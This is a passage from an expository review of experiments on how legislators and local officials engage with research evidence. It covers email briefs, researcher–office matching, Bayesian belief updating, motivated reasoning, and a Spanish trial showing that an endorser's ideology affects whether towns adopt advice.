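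In their abstract, Purtle and colleagues report the gap between 22.8% and 14.8% as 42.6%, apparently because they divided it by the average of the two rates. Most readers would expect them to divide by the lower rate, which gives about 54%. Reporting the gap as eight percentage points avoids the problem.

Even the effect on opens is uncertain. The researchers assigned whole states to each version so that legislators wouldn't share one version with colleagues who had received another. This left only about 17 states per group, and open rates varied widely between states. Email systems probably explain some of this variation, since a legislature whose server blocks tracking images will appear to open almost nothing. When the researchers allowed for differences between states, the odds of opening the first email were 1.21 times as high with costs as with national figures, but the confidence interval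 ran from 0.55 to 2.66. They calculated that the trial could reliably detect a difference in odds only if it was more than sixfold.

The cost estimates seem to have worked only on Democrats. Among Democrats, 28.4% opened the first email when it mentioned costs, compared with 19.3% when it gave national figures. The rates among Republicans were 17.4% and 17.8%. Email systems are a less likely explanation for this party difference, because Democrats and Republicans in the same state presumably use the same one. Yet in a 2017 survey of legislators, Republicans placed more value than Democrats on economic evidence about mental health and substance use, so officials' stated preferences are evidently a poor guide to which emails they will open.

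Making an email look personally relevant has worked better. *Cutting through the noise during crisis by enhancing the relevance of research* (2022) describes four quick trials that emailed fact sheets on subjects such as COVID-19, police violence and domestic violence to state legislators and to state and federal staff. According to Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022), putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee most often increased engagement. How common the problem was in the recipient's state mostly made no difference, which fits the weak results for state figures.

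These two tactics probably work for different reasons. Choosing members of a health committee gets a fact sheet on health to people who are more likely to need it, while a name in the subject line may only attract attention. Purtle and colleagues cite a 2018 marketing experiment, unrelated to policy, in which adding the recipient's first name raised opens by 20%. Personalization may not always raise open rates, however. In *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, 54.9% of people opened emails with a header cue that related the subject more closely to them, and 53.2% opened emails without one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

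### Timing and direct contact

Timing is harder to test than wording. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* points out that a study usually takes years, while a politician may have only weeks or months to take up an issue. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to send the same brief to some officials while a bill was under discussion and to others when it wasn't. The trials here didn't do that, but a research group at Penn State has tested two programmes that ask officials what they need and respond while they still need it.

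In the cheaper programme, researchers wrote one- or two-page fact sheets on questions that several legislative offices had raised. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 of these by email over about a year, starting in spring 2020. Another 1,016 received nothing. Each email went out in the name of the researcher who wrote the fact sheet and included an offer to answer questions. A mailing led on average to about two real exchanges, such as a meeting or a request to testify, or fewer than one for every 1,000 legislators.

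The researchers then searched legislators' social media posts for research language, such as "data shows" and "evidence-based". Those who received the emails wrote 24% more posts about COVID-19 that contained such language. Posts with technical terms rose by 67%, but posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. These posts are more informative than clicks because legislators chose to write them in public, without the researchers asking them anything. But a keyword search can't show whether legislators cited research accurately, or whether the emails changed their minds about masks or vaccines. The trial also provides little evidence about sending one brief, because it involved 75 emails and the chance to talk to their authors.

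In the more intensive programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a policy associate first meets congressional staff to find out what they are working on and what evidence they need, then matches them with researchers who know the subject. The researchers, trained in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, meet the staff, who can then ask them for briefs, testimony or comments on a draft bill.

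Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested this with 96 congressional offices during the 2019–2020 Congress, in a programme on child and family policy. A control group of offices received publicly available research materials without the matching, so the trial compares documents alone with personal contact. About six months later, staff in the matched offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but not for deciding on a policy or defending one.

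The bills are more interesting because they are a public record. In the six months after the programme began, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of these contained research language. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced at least one bill containing such language, but they do not make clear whether they mean percent or percentage points. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial, and the programme did not make offices more likely to introduce bills on children and families in general.

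This is good evidence that personal contact can change what congressional offices write, but weaker evidence that their policies came to match the research. A bill counted as containing research language even if it only called for a new study, and most bills never become law.

Matching researchers with offices takes far more staff time than email, but it produces much more demand for evidence. In an earlier pilot of the programme, described in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis. The two mailings about childhood trauma produced 38 requests from more than 6,000 legislators. Offices that agree to work with researchers are probably more interested in research to begin with, so matching probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a brief that an office has asked for is much less likely to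 go unopened or unread than one it hasn't.

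## How officials revise their beliefs when shown evidence

Most officials who read a brief already have some idea of whether the policy works. How far they should change their minds depends on how sure they were and how precise the new evidence is. To judge whether someone moved too little or too much, researchers usually use Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for combining an existing belief with new information.

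### The benchmark

Suppose an official expects a training programme to raise participants' earnings by 10%. She isn't certain, and the standard deviation of her prior belief is 5 points, meaning she sees roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 5% and 15%. She then reads about a study that puts the effect at 2%. If her uncertainty and the study's both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, her new belief should be a weighted average of the two figures:

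$$\text{new belief} = (1-w)\times\text{prior} + w\times\text{study}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}+\sigma^2_{\text{study}}}$$

Here σ_prior is the standard deviation of the prior belief, and σ_study is the study's standard error, which measures how far its estimate is likely to be from the truth. If the standard error is 2.5 points, *w* is 25/(25 + 6.25), or 0.8, and her new belief should be 3.6%. If the standard error is 10 points, *w* is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, and her belief should fall only to 8.4%.

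Variance neglect means giving an imprecise study nearly the same weight as a precise one. For example, a reader who moves halfway towards any study's estimate would end up at 6% in both cases, which is too small a change for the precise study and too large for the imprecise one.

An official who barely changes her estimate may still be reasonable. If the standard deviation of her prior had been 1 point instead of 5, even the precise study should have moved her only to 8.9%. Researchers who don't measure how sure people were beforehand can't tell whether a small change reflects confidence or bias. With her original prior, she should also move less if the study comes from elsewhere. If the programme's effect typically differs by 5 points from one place to another, she should give a precise study from another place a weight of only 0.44, which would bring her estimate to 6.4%.

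### What Brazilian officials did with one study

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports both the experiment with Brazilian mayors on taxpayer letters and a separate experiment on beliefs. For the second, the researchers recruited 764 officials from 579 municipalities during breaks at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Almost half were mayors, and most of the others were local legislators or heads of municipal departments. Few studies in this field have had so many participants with real power over policy.

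Each official guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The average guess was 0.42 standard deviations, about twice the gain associated with an extra year of high school in Brazil. The researchers then offered each official the result of one of four randomized studies, telling them only where it took place and how many children took part: Jamaica (130), Michigan (123), Colombia (1,420) or several US states (4,667).

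To measure how much officials wanted this information, the researchers gave each of them 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and asked how many they would give up to see the result. Officials offered 45 tickets on average, which Hjort and colleagues valued at about $36, and 99% offered something. They offered about 9% more for the large studies than for the small ones. The tickets were the officials' own, so the offers show personal interest, not what they would spend from a public budget. The computer usually required no tickets, so at least 80% of participants saw the result whatever they had offered, and the findings on beliefs don't come only from the keenest officials.

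On average, officials gave about one-third of the weight to the study and two-thirds to their prior when they revised their beliefs. Their estimates rose by 0.10 standard deviations after they saw the Jamaican study, which had found a large effect, and fell by 0.07 after they saw the large US study, which had found a small one. Many officials then saw a second study and gave it less weight than the first. That fits the formula, because taking the first study into account should have made them surer of their beliefs.

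Individual officials reacted very differently from one another. About 28% didn't change their estimate at all, 43% moved part of the way towards the study's result, 13% went past it, and 15% moved in the opposite direction. Some of the estimates appear unchanged only because the tablet accepted answers in steps of 0.1, so a shift from 0.46 to 0.54 would have been recorded as no change. Some officials may also have been very sure of their first guess. Hjort and colleagues doubt that such confidence explains all the unchanged estimates, since nearly all of these officials had been willing to pay for the result. However, people may pay for information out of curiosity.

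Officials gave more weight to the large studies, but they gave studies from Jamaica and Colombia no more weight than studies from the United States, which surprised the researchers. This may be because officials disagreed about which country was most like their own. In a follow-up survey, some preferred the Latin American and Caribbean studies because living standards there were closer to Brazil's, while others preferred the US studies and thought US governments had similar capacity to their own. American officials cared more about similarity. In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) asked 2,079 staff of state and district education agencies to choose between pairs of hypothetical studies of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. They preferred studies from places with poverty rates and racial composition like their own, and were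 7.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study from a similar type of area, such as a rural one.

Hjort and colleagues also calculated that officials responded too weakly to sample size, but they call the calculation suggestive, and it seems weak evidence of a mistake. If a study's uncertainty depends only on its size, the Colombian study should have had about 11 times as much influence, relative to the prior, as the Jamaican one, but it had 1.8 times as much. The large US study should have had 38 times as much influence as the Michigan one, but it had 5.4 times as much. However, the officials were predicting the effect in their own municipality, which even a huge study elsewhere leaves uncertain. If effects vary between places by 0.15 standard deviations, the ideal ratios fall to about 2.1 and 2.4. The officials' response to sample size was then roughly right in the first comparison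 and too strong in the second.

They found little sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing view and discount evidence that doesn't. Officials gave no extra weight to results that were even higher than their initially high guesses or even lower than their initially low ones, and if anything gave them slightly less.

### Good news and imprecise news

Because Hjort and colleagues asked for a single best guess, they couldn't calculate how much each official should have changed their estimate. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, solved this by asking participants to spread probabilities over a range of possible effects. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, defined as government programme officers,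 evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and staff of aid agencies.

The policymakers expected development programmes to have larger effects than the researchers did, and they were more confident in their estimates despite knowing less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville then showed participants hypothetical results for a cash transfer or school meals programme, centred two percentage points above or below each person's own estimate. Some participants saw a narrow confidence interval, some a wide one and some none.

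People responded more to good news than to bad news. When Vivalt and Coville excluded only extreme answers, participants gave results above their expectations 17 points more weight than results below them, on a scale where 100 means adopting the study's figure. When they kept only answers with a weight between 0 and 100, as the formula requires, the gap shrank to 8 points and could have been due to chance. Only 55% of answers fell in that range, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how one treats the others. The equivalent gap in Brazil was 2 points, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the two experiments don't clearly contradict each other.

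The evidence for variance neglect is weaker than its prominence in the paper suggests. Participants who saw wide intervals gave the results too much weight compared with those who saw narrow ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. Participants clearly noticed imprecision in another part of the survey. When asked to divide money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, those who had seen wide intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less. Participants may have disliked uncertain results when dividing money but failed to allow properly for the uncertainty when revising their beliefs.

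To see how much these biases matter, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six studies of cash transfers. The participant ends up believing that the programme raises school enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.1 the formula gives. The more serious error is that the range in which they are 95% sure the effect lies is 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2, so they will pay too little attention to a seventh study. Researchers and aid staff had similar biases to policymakers, which suggests that technical training doesn't remove these biases.

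### Telling good evidence from bad

*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* describes three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. On average, they considered a study less informative if it was imprecise, used a convenience sample (whoever was easy to recruit) or showed only a correlation. But most of them still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence. More professionalized politicians were no better at judging evidence.

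An official who sees a carefully hedged estimate next to a large, unreliable one may well follow the large one. This is a concern for anyone who wants briefs to improve decisions, because small, weak studies often produce the largest estimates.

Nakajima's education officials also had trouble with research design. They were 14 points more likely to choose a study with ten sites than one with a single site. But they had no clear preference between studies that compared winners and losers of a school admission lottery and studies that simply compared charter school students with others. The lottery design is far better at isolating the effect of the school, and under federal law, these officials are supposed to treat experiments as the strongest evidence. Each additional correct answer on an 11-question test of scientific reasoning made officials 1.3 points more likely to choose the lottery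 studies. Many of those who scored lower probably didn't see why a lottery mattered.

In Washington, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues, in *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, tested whether a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, is more persuasive than one study. They had six coordinated experiments on whether telling voters about politicians' performance affects turnout and voting, all of which had found little or no effect. Their 55 participants worked mostly for non-profit organizations, and only 21% were government employees. Each heard four short talks in a random order:

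- one of the six experiments
- a meta-analysis of five of them
- an outside study of corruption audits in Brazil, which had found large effects on voting
- a placebo talk about future projects

Before the talks and after each one, participants predicted the result of an experiment they hadn't heard about. Compared with the placebo, the meta-analysis had a significant effect on four of six outcomes, including correct predictions, and the single experiment had a significant effect on none. But this doesn't show that the meta-analysis worked better than the single experiment, for the same reason that the nutrition trial didn't show an effect of Haddad's name. A direct comparison of the two found a significant difference on only one outcome, the share of an imaginary $1 million that participants would spend on informing voters. Each comparison had fewer than 50 people, so this study could have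 missed a considerable advantage for the meta-analysis on the other outcomes.

Participants did learn from the event as a whole. The share who correctly predicted no significant effect on voting rose from 27% to 71% in about 80 minutes. This comparison had no control group, but few people would have changed their predictions so much without hearing any results.

### When evidence conflicts with political attitudes

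Development programmes and voter information rarely divide officials along party lines. On questions that do, officials are more likely to engage in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits their identity or existing position. The best-known evidence of this among politicians comes from Denmark, where Baekgaard and colleagues showed 954 politicians figures on the performance of two suppliers of a public service and asked which was doing better. Some politicians saw the suppliers labelled only as A and B, while others saw one labelled public and the other private. The figures clearly favoured one supplier, but politicians who saw the public and private labels tended to misread the figures in line with their existing views on privatization.

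The more evidence politicians saw, the more their answers followed these attitudes, Baekgaard and colleagues report in Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. The researchers had expected that enough evidence would overcome the attitudes. About 1,000 Danish citizens reacted in much the same way as the politicians. Part of the reason may be that longer tables are harder to read, so people fall back on what they already think. Whatever the reason, adding more figures to a brief seems a poor way to persuade its opponents.

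Christensen and Moynihan, two public administration researchers, ran a version in which people had to write an argument for their answer. This made members of the public rely less on their attitudes, but politicians relied on them more. This may be because people with stronger convictions are more likely to enter politics. Politicians also have more practice defending a position and more to lose by being inconsistent. Asking an official to respond to a brief in writing could therefore harden their opposition.

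Civil servants and aid staff may also be biased when they interpret evidence. Vivalt and Coville cite an experiment by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), who found several biases in how policy professionals interpreted information. Discussion with colleagues somewhat improved their judgement, which suggests that the effect of having to explain their reasoning depends on the audience.

Other researchers have reached more hopeful conclusions. Bergan, Amakoh and Carnahan write in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* that credible research can shift people's views, and that its quality mattered more than ideology even among partisan officials. Nakajima cites an experiment by Lee (2021) in which elected US officials took account of expert evidence on needle exchanges, rent control and bans on genetically modified food. These topics are divisive, so divisiveness doesn't always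 lead to motivated reasoning.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in design. In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues tested for bias by comparing officials who guessed high about the effect of a childhood programme with those who guessed low. An official who expects an effect of 0.5 standard deviations rather than 0.3 has little personal stake in that number, and their party probably has no position on it. The Danish researchers measured attitudes to privatization, on which left and right have long disagreed, and then labelled the figures "public" and "private". If the Brazilian officials had read about a programme closely associated with one party, they might have responded more like the Danes.

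The researchers also asked different questions. A politician with long experience of private contractors may have good grounds to doubt one set of figures, and the formula would allow them to give their prior a lot of weight. That is reasonable when they are asked whether private suppliers are better in general, but not when they are asked which of two suppliers has the better figures. The Danish design is therefore much better at separating bias from confidence. The Brazilian analysis looked for bias in the average response, so it could easily have missed a small group of officials who dismissed unwelcome results.

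The Brazilian officials answered privately on a tablet and didn't have to defend their answers to anyone. Christensen and Moynihan's results suggest that they might have been less willing to revise their beliefs if they had needed to justify themselves, as politicians usually do when they announce a decision.

Officials can also be biased in choosing which evidence to read. *The Politics of Evidence Selection* reports an experiment in which Austrian political candidates chose between two kinds of evidence on cutting benefits for immigrants. One showed that cuts reduce the number of migrants who arrive, and the other showed that cuts increase poverty among immigrants. Candidates from the far-right Freedom Party disproportionately clicked on the evidence that suited their position, while those from centrist parties were more balanced. Experiments that give everyone the same document prevent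 this kind of selection, so they probably understate how much attitudes affect what officials learn.

### When a favoured programme fails

Officials can accept a disappointing result and draw unhelpful lessons from it. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) ran a large trial of small financial incentives to open college savings accounts, which most US states offer. The incentives didn't significantly increase participation. Briscese and List then surveyed officials who run savings programmes, most of whom had expected the incentives to work, and told a random half of the officials the result.

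Officials who learned the result became less optimistic about the incentives, as they should have. According to Briscese and List, they also wanted fewer experiments. The public still supported policy experiments after hearing the same news, although people lost some trust in the institutions that had run the programme. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago differs somewhat, describing officials as less interested in expanding the incentives and more interested in funding new evaluations, but also more doubtful about the scientific approach in general. Wanting more evaluations is hard to reconcile with wanting fewer experiments, so this finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

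Briscese and List (2026) describe a replication, now under way, in a plan published under the same title. It surveys 100 to 300 state officials about letters that tell employees how much their colleagues save for retirement. These letters also had no effect in a published trial. One group of officials sees the result, and another sees the result with an explanation of why the study is reliable. The explanation should help if officials turn against experiments because they distrust the study, but it probably won't if they dislike bad news about programmes like their own.

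### Making evidence easier to use

Some apparent bias may just be difficulty with arithmetic. For *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 US federal employees for the most they would pay to fund hypothetical programmes, given the number of people reached, the result for each person and how long it lasted. Working out the total benefit takes several steps. If a programme reaches a million people, gets an extra 10% of them to click on an advert, and one in 100 of those then joins a health group for a year, the benefit is 1,000 person-years of membership.

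When a programme's impact was ten times as large, officials were willing to pay only about twice as much for it. This may be reasonable, since an official may value launching a programme whatever its size. But two simple aids raised the figure to between three and four times. One placed two versions of a programme side by side, and the other showed the annual cost for each person who benefited. Officials could have worked out all of this information from the description, so their weak response to impact was at least partly due to the difficulty of the task. The side-by-side version may have helped too much, though, since it made obvious which numbers the researchers wanted officials to compare.

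Brief writers also have to decide how to express uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers, not officials, how much they would pay for studies of different precision. For the most precise study, the workers offered 22 tokens when they saw its 95% confidence interval and 26 when they saw the equivalent sample size. For the least precise, they offered 17 with the interval and 15 with the sample size. The formula gives about 40 for the first study and 5 for the second, so sample sizes brought the offers only a little closer to the right values. The workers also paid more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% one, although both contain the same information. Giving the sample size in a brief is easy and probably helps, but a plain statement that a result is uncertain, which these experiments didn't test, may be more useful.

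The strongest evidence for explaining how an estimate was obtained comes from a second experiment in Nakajima's survey. Officials predicted how much charter schools in a poor urban district would raise maths scores. On average, they expected almost no difference from other public schools. Some then saw researchers' estimate of 0.25 standard deviations, while others saw the same estimate with a short, plain explanation of how the researchers had used admission lotteries to obtain it. Nakajima measured the officials' beliefs immediately and again six weeks later.

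| | Weight on the estimate at once | Weight six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Estimate with explanation | 34.3% | 20.2% |

The explanation made no difference at first. Six weeks later, officials who had read it still gave the estimate more than half the weight they had given it initially, while those who had seen only the number had nearly returned to their earlier beliefs. With these weights, an official who started at 0.03 standard deviations would move to about 0.11 immediately in either group, then fall back to 0.08 with the explanation or 0.05 without it. The weights may include some drift towards the estimate that would have happened anyway, but both groups saw the same number, so drift is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

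Nakajima attributes the lasting effect to officials' understanding of where the number came from. This makes sense, because a story about children winning and losing a lottery is easier to remember than an effect size. Explaining the method may also have made the estimate seem more trustworthy, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. The experiment covered only one topic and one kind of explanation, but a few sentences on method take up little room in a brief.

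### How long the changes last

Nakajima's follow-up is unusual because most of these studies measured beliefs only soon after presenting the evidence. Hjort and colleagues measured beliefs about childhood programmes within minutes, and Vivalt and Coville did so during a survey that typically took half an hour. The Washington event lasted an afternoon. The nutrition trial followed people for longer but lost too many of them to tell whether any change in belief lasted. These studies therefore mostly measure first reactions, and the fall from 35.5% to 7.2% shows how misleading those can be.

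More intensive briefings can change beliefs for longer. In the experiment on taxpayer letters, Hjort and colleagues still found an effect on beliefs 15 to 24 months after mayors attended a 45-minute session and took home a printed brief. Some of their municipalities had also begun using the letters by then, which may have reminded the mayors of the subject.

Even a lasting change in belief may not affect what an official recommends. In Nakajima's follow-up survey, 34.6% of officials who had read the explanation mentioned research when describing what informed their views on charter schools, compared with 18% of the control group. Nakajima also asked officials to rank education issues by priority and told them that their local agency would consider their answers. Those who had read the explanation ranked charter schools no higher than the others did. This is reasonable because an official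 can come to think that charter schools work better than expected and still believe that other problems are more urgent.

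## Whether the sender matters more than the content

The experiments on belief mostly presented evidence with no political sender attached, but real briefs usually carry the logo of an organization that officials already like or dislike. A common summary of the research is that the messenger matters more than the message. The best evidence on this comes from Spain, where García-Hombrados and colleagues had rival institutions endorse the same advice to thousands of local governments, then checked which ones followed it. Adoption increased by 65% when the sender and the official shared an ideology. This result appears in both their 2024 working paper, which gives the details, and the abstract of the version published in the *American Economic Review* in July 2026.

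### Advice about Wikipedia

The researchers wanted a policy that was cheap, effective and politically neutral, so that any difference in officials' reactions would come from the sender. They chose improving a town's Wikipedia page. An earlier randomized trial by Hinnosaar and colleagues had found that improving the pages of Spanish towns increased overnight stays by 9%. García-Hombrados and colleagues later surveyed local officials, and about 95% considered the idea neither left-wing nor right-wing.

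The trial covered 5,678 municipalities that had some tourism and a mayor whose party the researchers could place on the left or right. They divided these at random into six groups of about 950. The control group received nothing, and each of the others received emails about the Wikipedia research with a different endorser:

- a think tank on the mayor's side (the progressive Fundación Alternativas for the left, the conservative FAES for the right)
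- the think tank on the opposite side
- a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), who was also one of the trial's authors
- a newspaper on the mayor's side (elDiario.es for the left, *El Mundo* for the right)
- the newspaper on the opposite side

The three policy briefs had identical text, and so did the two newspaper articles. Every email came from the same small tourism institute with the same subject line, so officials learned who the endorser was only after opening it. The email then made the endorser's politics clear, describing FAES as a conservative think tank chaired by José María Aznar, a former prime minister, and Alternativas as a progressive one directed by a former Socialist deputy. Few briefs label their authors this clearly, so an ordinary logo may have a smaller effect.

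The campaign also involved much more than a single email. Between May and December 2022 the researchers sent more than a dozen reminders, and a company phoned town halls to tell them about the emails. Two coders who didn't know what each town had received then searched each page's edit history for the recommended changes, such as new photographs or details of local festivals.

| Endorser | Towns that made a recommended change | Difference from control, in percentage points |
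|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.55% | |
| Aligned think tank | 4.23% | +1.68 |
| Opposed think tank | 2.74% | +0.19 |
| LSE professor | 3.49% | +0.94 |
| Aligned newspaper | 4.22% | +1.67 |
| Opposed newspaper | 2.96% | +0.41 |

Taken together, the aligned endorsers raised adoption by 1.67 percentage points, the 65% increase reported in the abstract. The opposed endorsers raised it by 0.30 points, which could easily be chance. Of the 941 towns in the control group, 24 made a recommended change, compared with about 40 in each of the two aligned groups. An appendix to the working paper gives adoption with aligned endorsers as 4.81%, but the main results imply 4.22%.

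So even after seven months of reminders from an ally, more than 95% of towns didn't make a free and simple improvement. Before the results were public, 84 academic researchers predicted that 34% of towns would act with an aligned endorser, 28% with the LSE, 21% with an opposed endorser and 14% with no email. They ranked the four conditions correctly, but their predictions were five to eight times too high.

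### How firm the result is

The most convincing comparison is between aligned and opposed endorsers. The gap of 1.37 points is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), and the comparison tests the sender's effect directly, which was not done for the claim about Haddad's name in the nutrition trial. The timing of the edits also suggests that the emails caused them. The treated towns made 30% of the recommended changes on the days when the researchers sent emails or the days after, though these days made up 17% of the study period. In the same months of 2019, before the trial, the groups had hardly differed.

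The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for aligned endorsers of about 0.2 to 3.1 points. Before the trial, García-Hombrados and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect increases of about 2.3 points or more over the control group. They believe the true threshold was lower because the calculation ignored the precision gained by grouping similar towns before randomizing. The standard error they later reported implies a threshold of about 2.1 points, still above the 1.67-point effect they found.

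An effect below the threshold can be real, but the estimate is likely to be too high. With that standard error, an estimate has to reach about 1.5 points to be significant. If the true effect were 1 point, the trial would miss it about three times in four, and the significant increases it did find would average 1.9 points, nearly double the true effect. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find an increase smaller than 65%.

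Errors in classifying officials would work in the opposite direction, making alignment look less important than it is. About 20% of the officials who answered the later survey placed themselves on a different side from the one the researchers had assigned to their municipality, although the mismatch was smaller among mayors and councillors. Some "aligned" emails therefore reached people who disagreed with the endorser.

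The result also depends a good deal on a few towns. The sample included the 60 municipalities from the original Wikipedia experiment, roughly 20 of which were in the aligned groups. Adoption in those 20 or so was about 40 points higher than in comparable control towns. Among all the other municipalities, the effect of an aligned endorser was 1.35 points, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The 60 were mostly larger towns, and across the whole sample the effect was concentrated in the most populous third (3.9 points, against about half a point elsewhere). The researchers suggest that larger towns have more staff to make such changes. That is plausible, but they hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

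In their registered plan for the trial in *Why Research (Does Not) Affect Policy*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues proposed to track the number of words and photographs on each page, as well as new information on subjects such as festivals. Aligned endorsers had no detectable effect on the number of words or photographs on the Spanish pages. The coders' yes-or-no judgement is probably a better measure, since most edits had nothing to do with the advice and other Wikipedia users reversed about 30% of the recommended ones. But the plan listed ten hypotheses, and with that many tests, *p*-values of 0.02 and 0.03 are only moderate evidence.

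It is also unclear whether the towns gained anything. García-Hombrados and colleagues estimate that using an opposed endorser instead of an aligned one costs each municipality €2,192 a year, assuming each improved page brings in €160,000. But they found no increase in tourists' card payments through one large bank in towns whose pages had changed. They note that most of the edits were minor and that the data covered only a few months. The €2,192 figure is therefore very speculative, though this doesn't affect the findings about senders.

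### Reading and believing an opponent

A sender could affect adoption by changing who reads the advice, who believes it, or who acts on it. Differences in reading don't seem to explain the result. In 57% of the treated municipalities, someone opened at least one of the tracked emails, and in 12% someone clicked on a link. Neither figure differed clearly between endorsers, so officials were about as willing to open emails and links from the other side as from their own. They didn't need to click to see the recommended changes, because the email itself listed them.

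To test belief, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment in April and May 2023. They invited 17,044 local policymakers, and 1,600 of them, mostly councillors and mayors, completed the survey, but the experiment's main analysis covers only 951. The subject was roadside signs that display the number of traffic deaths. Nearly 90% of participants expected such signs to reduce accidents. Participants then read a summary of a *Science* study that found the signs increase accidents. The summary was the same for everyone except for its endorser, which was an aligned think tank, an opposed think tank or the LSE.

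Participants said whether they believed the study and whether they would put up the signs if their goal was to reduce accidents.

| Endorser | Believed the study | Would put up the signs | Believed the study but would still put up the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned think tank | 68% | 56% | 40% |
| LSE | 70% | 52% | 36% |
| Opposed think tank | 50% | 66% | 30% |

The LSE and the aligned think tank were equally persuasive, and the opposed think tank was much less so. This suggests that the sender affects beliefs mainly because people discount findings from opponents, rather than because they give allies extra credit. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group read the study without an endorser, and the LSE's prestige may have made it more persuasive than a sender that was merely distant from Spanish politics. Still, half of the participants believed an unwelcome finding from the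 opposed think tank, so an opposed sender does not make evidence useless.

The gap of 18 to 21 points in belief is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers added this experiment after they registered their plan, which had mentioned only a descriptive survey. Fewer than one in ten of those invited responded. Officials from towns in the earlier trial also got the same kind of endorser again, so some had already received months of emails endorsed by an opponent. That probably mattered little, since at most about 10% of officials in any treated group remembered the emails.

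### From belief to action

An aligned think tank and the LSE changed beliefs by similar amounts in the survey, but aligned endorsers increased adoption by nearly twice as much as the LSE did in the Wikipedia trial. García-Hombrados and colleagues infer that ideological alignment also matters when officials who have accepted the evidence decide whether to act on it.

The researchers considered two explanations for this. Cost is unlikely, because editing Wikipedia is free and the email linked to instructions. Party discipline doesn't fit well either. FAES and Alternativas have historical ties to Spain's two main parties, but an aligned endorser had about the same effect on mayors from smaller parties. Another possibility is that an ally's endorsement gives officials political cover, because colleagues are less likely to object to an idea from their own side, but the trial didn't measure this.

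The difference in adoption between the LSE and the aligned endorsers could easily be chance (*p* = 0.34), though, so there may be nothing to explain. It amounts to about seven towns in the groups that received a policy brief. The two experiments also required different things of officials. Adding a photograph to a web page is a small new task, while rejecting the road signs means giving up an idea that almost everyone finds sensible.

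The survey itself has better evidence of a gap between belief and action. More than half of the officials who believed the study said they would still put up the signs, whoever endorsed it. The share was 58% with an aligned think tank, 51% with the LSE and 60% with an opposed think tank. An aligned endorser increased belief by 18 points compared with an opposed one, but reduced willingness to put up the signs by only nine points. Perhaps these officials thought their own roads were different, or didn't want to abandon a common-sense measure because of one study. Some may have misread the question.

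### Allies, opponents and neutral experts

*Informer ideology matters*, a summary of the trial by García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues for the "la Caixa" Foundation, lists among its key points that information from the academic institution, the LSE, had no statistically significant influence. This doesn't show that neutral experts are ineffective, because the trial was too small to settle the question. The estimate was an increase of 0.94 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.7 to 2.6, so the LSE may have had no effect or a larger one than the aligned endorsers appeared to have.

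The LSE professor differed from the think tanks in more than ideology. He was an academic at a foreign university, while former politicians led both think tanks. If the aligned think tanks really were more effective, it could be because politicians listen to other politicians more than to scientists, or to compatriots more than to outsiders. A better test would compare a neutral Spanish university with a neutral association of mayors.

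Officials may also disagree about who is neutral. Endorsement by the LSE increased adoption by 2.4 points among left-wing municipalities, while the estimate for right-wing ones was slightly below zero. Endorsement by an aligned institution also appeared to increase adoption more on the left (2.7 points against 0.5). Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the second may reflect FAES having less prestige among right-wing mayors than Alternativas had among left-wing ones.

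The researchers expected a supposedly aligned endorser to have less effect on mayors from Catalan, Basque and Galician nationalist parties, who might see any national think tank as an opponent. The estimated effect on these mayors was instead larger, at about 3.3 points compared with 1.1 for other mayors. With so few adoptions, this difference may be noise, but the same is true of the subgroup results that are easier to explain.

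Endorsements from politicians seem to attract interest too. In *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, Pereira (2022) worked with a non-profit organization that was promoting a policy to local representatives in the United States. The campaign randomly varied whether the policy was endorsed by politicians from the representative's own party, the other party or both. Representatives were more interested when the endorsement came from their own party alone than when it came from the other party or both. Endorsements from both parties attracted no more interest than endorsements from the other party alone. This counts against collecting signatures from both sides to look balanced, although Pereira measured interest in the policy, not its adoption.

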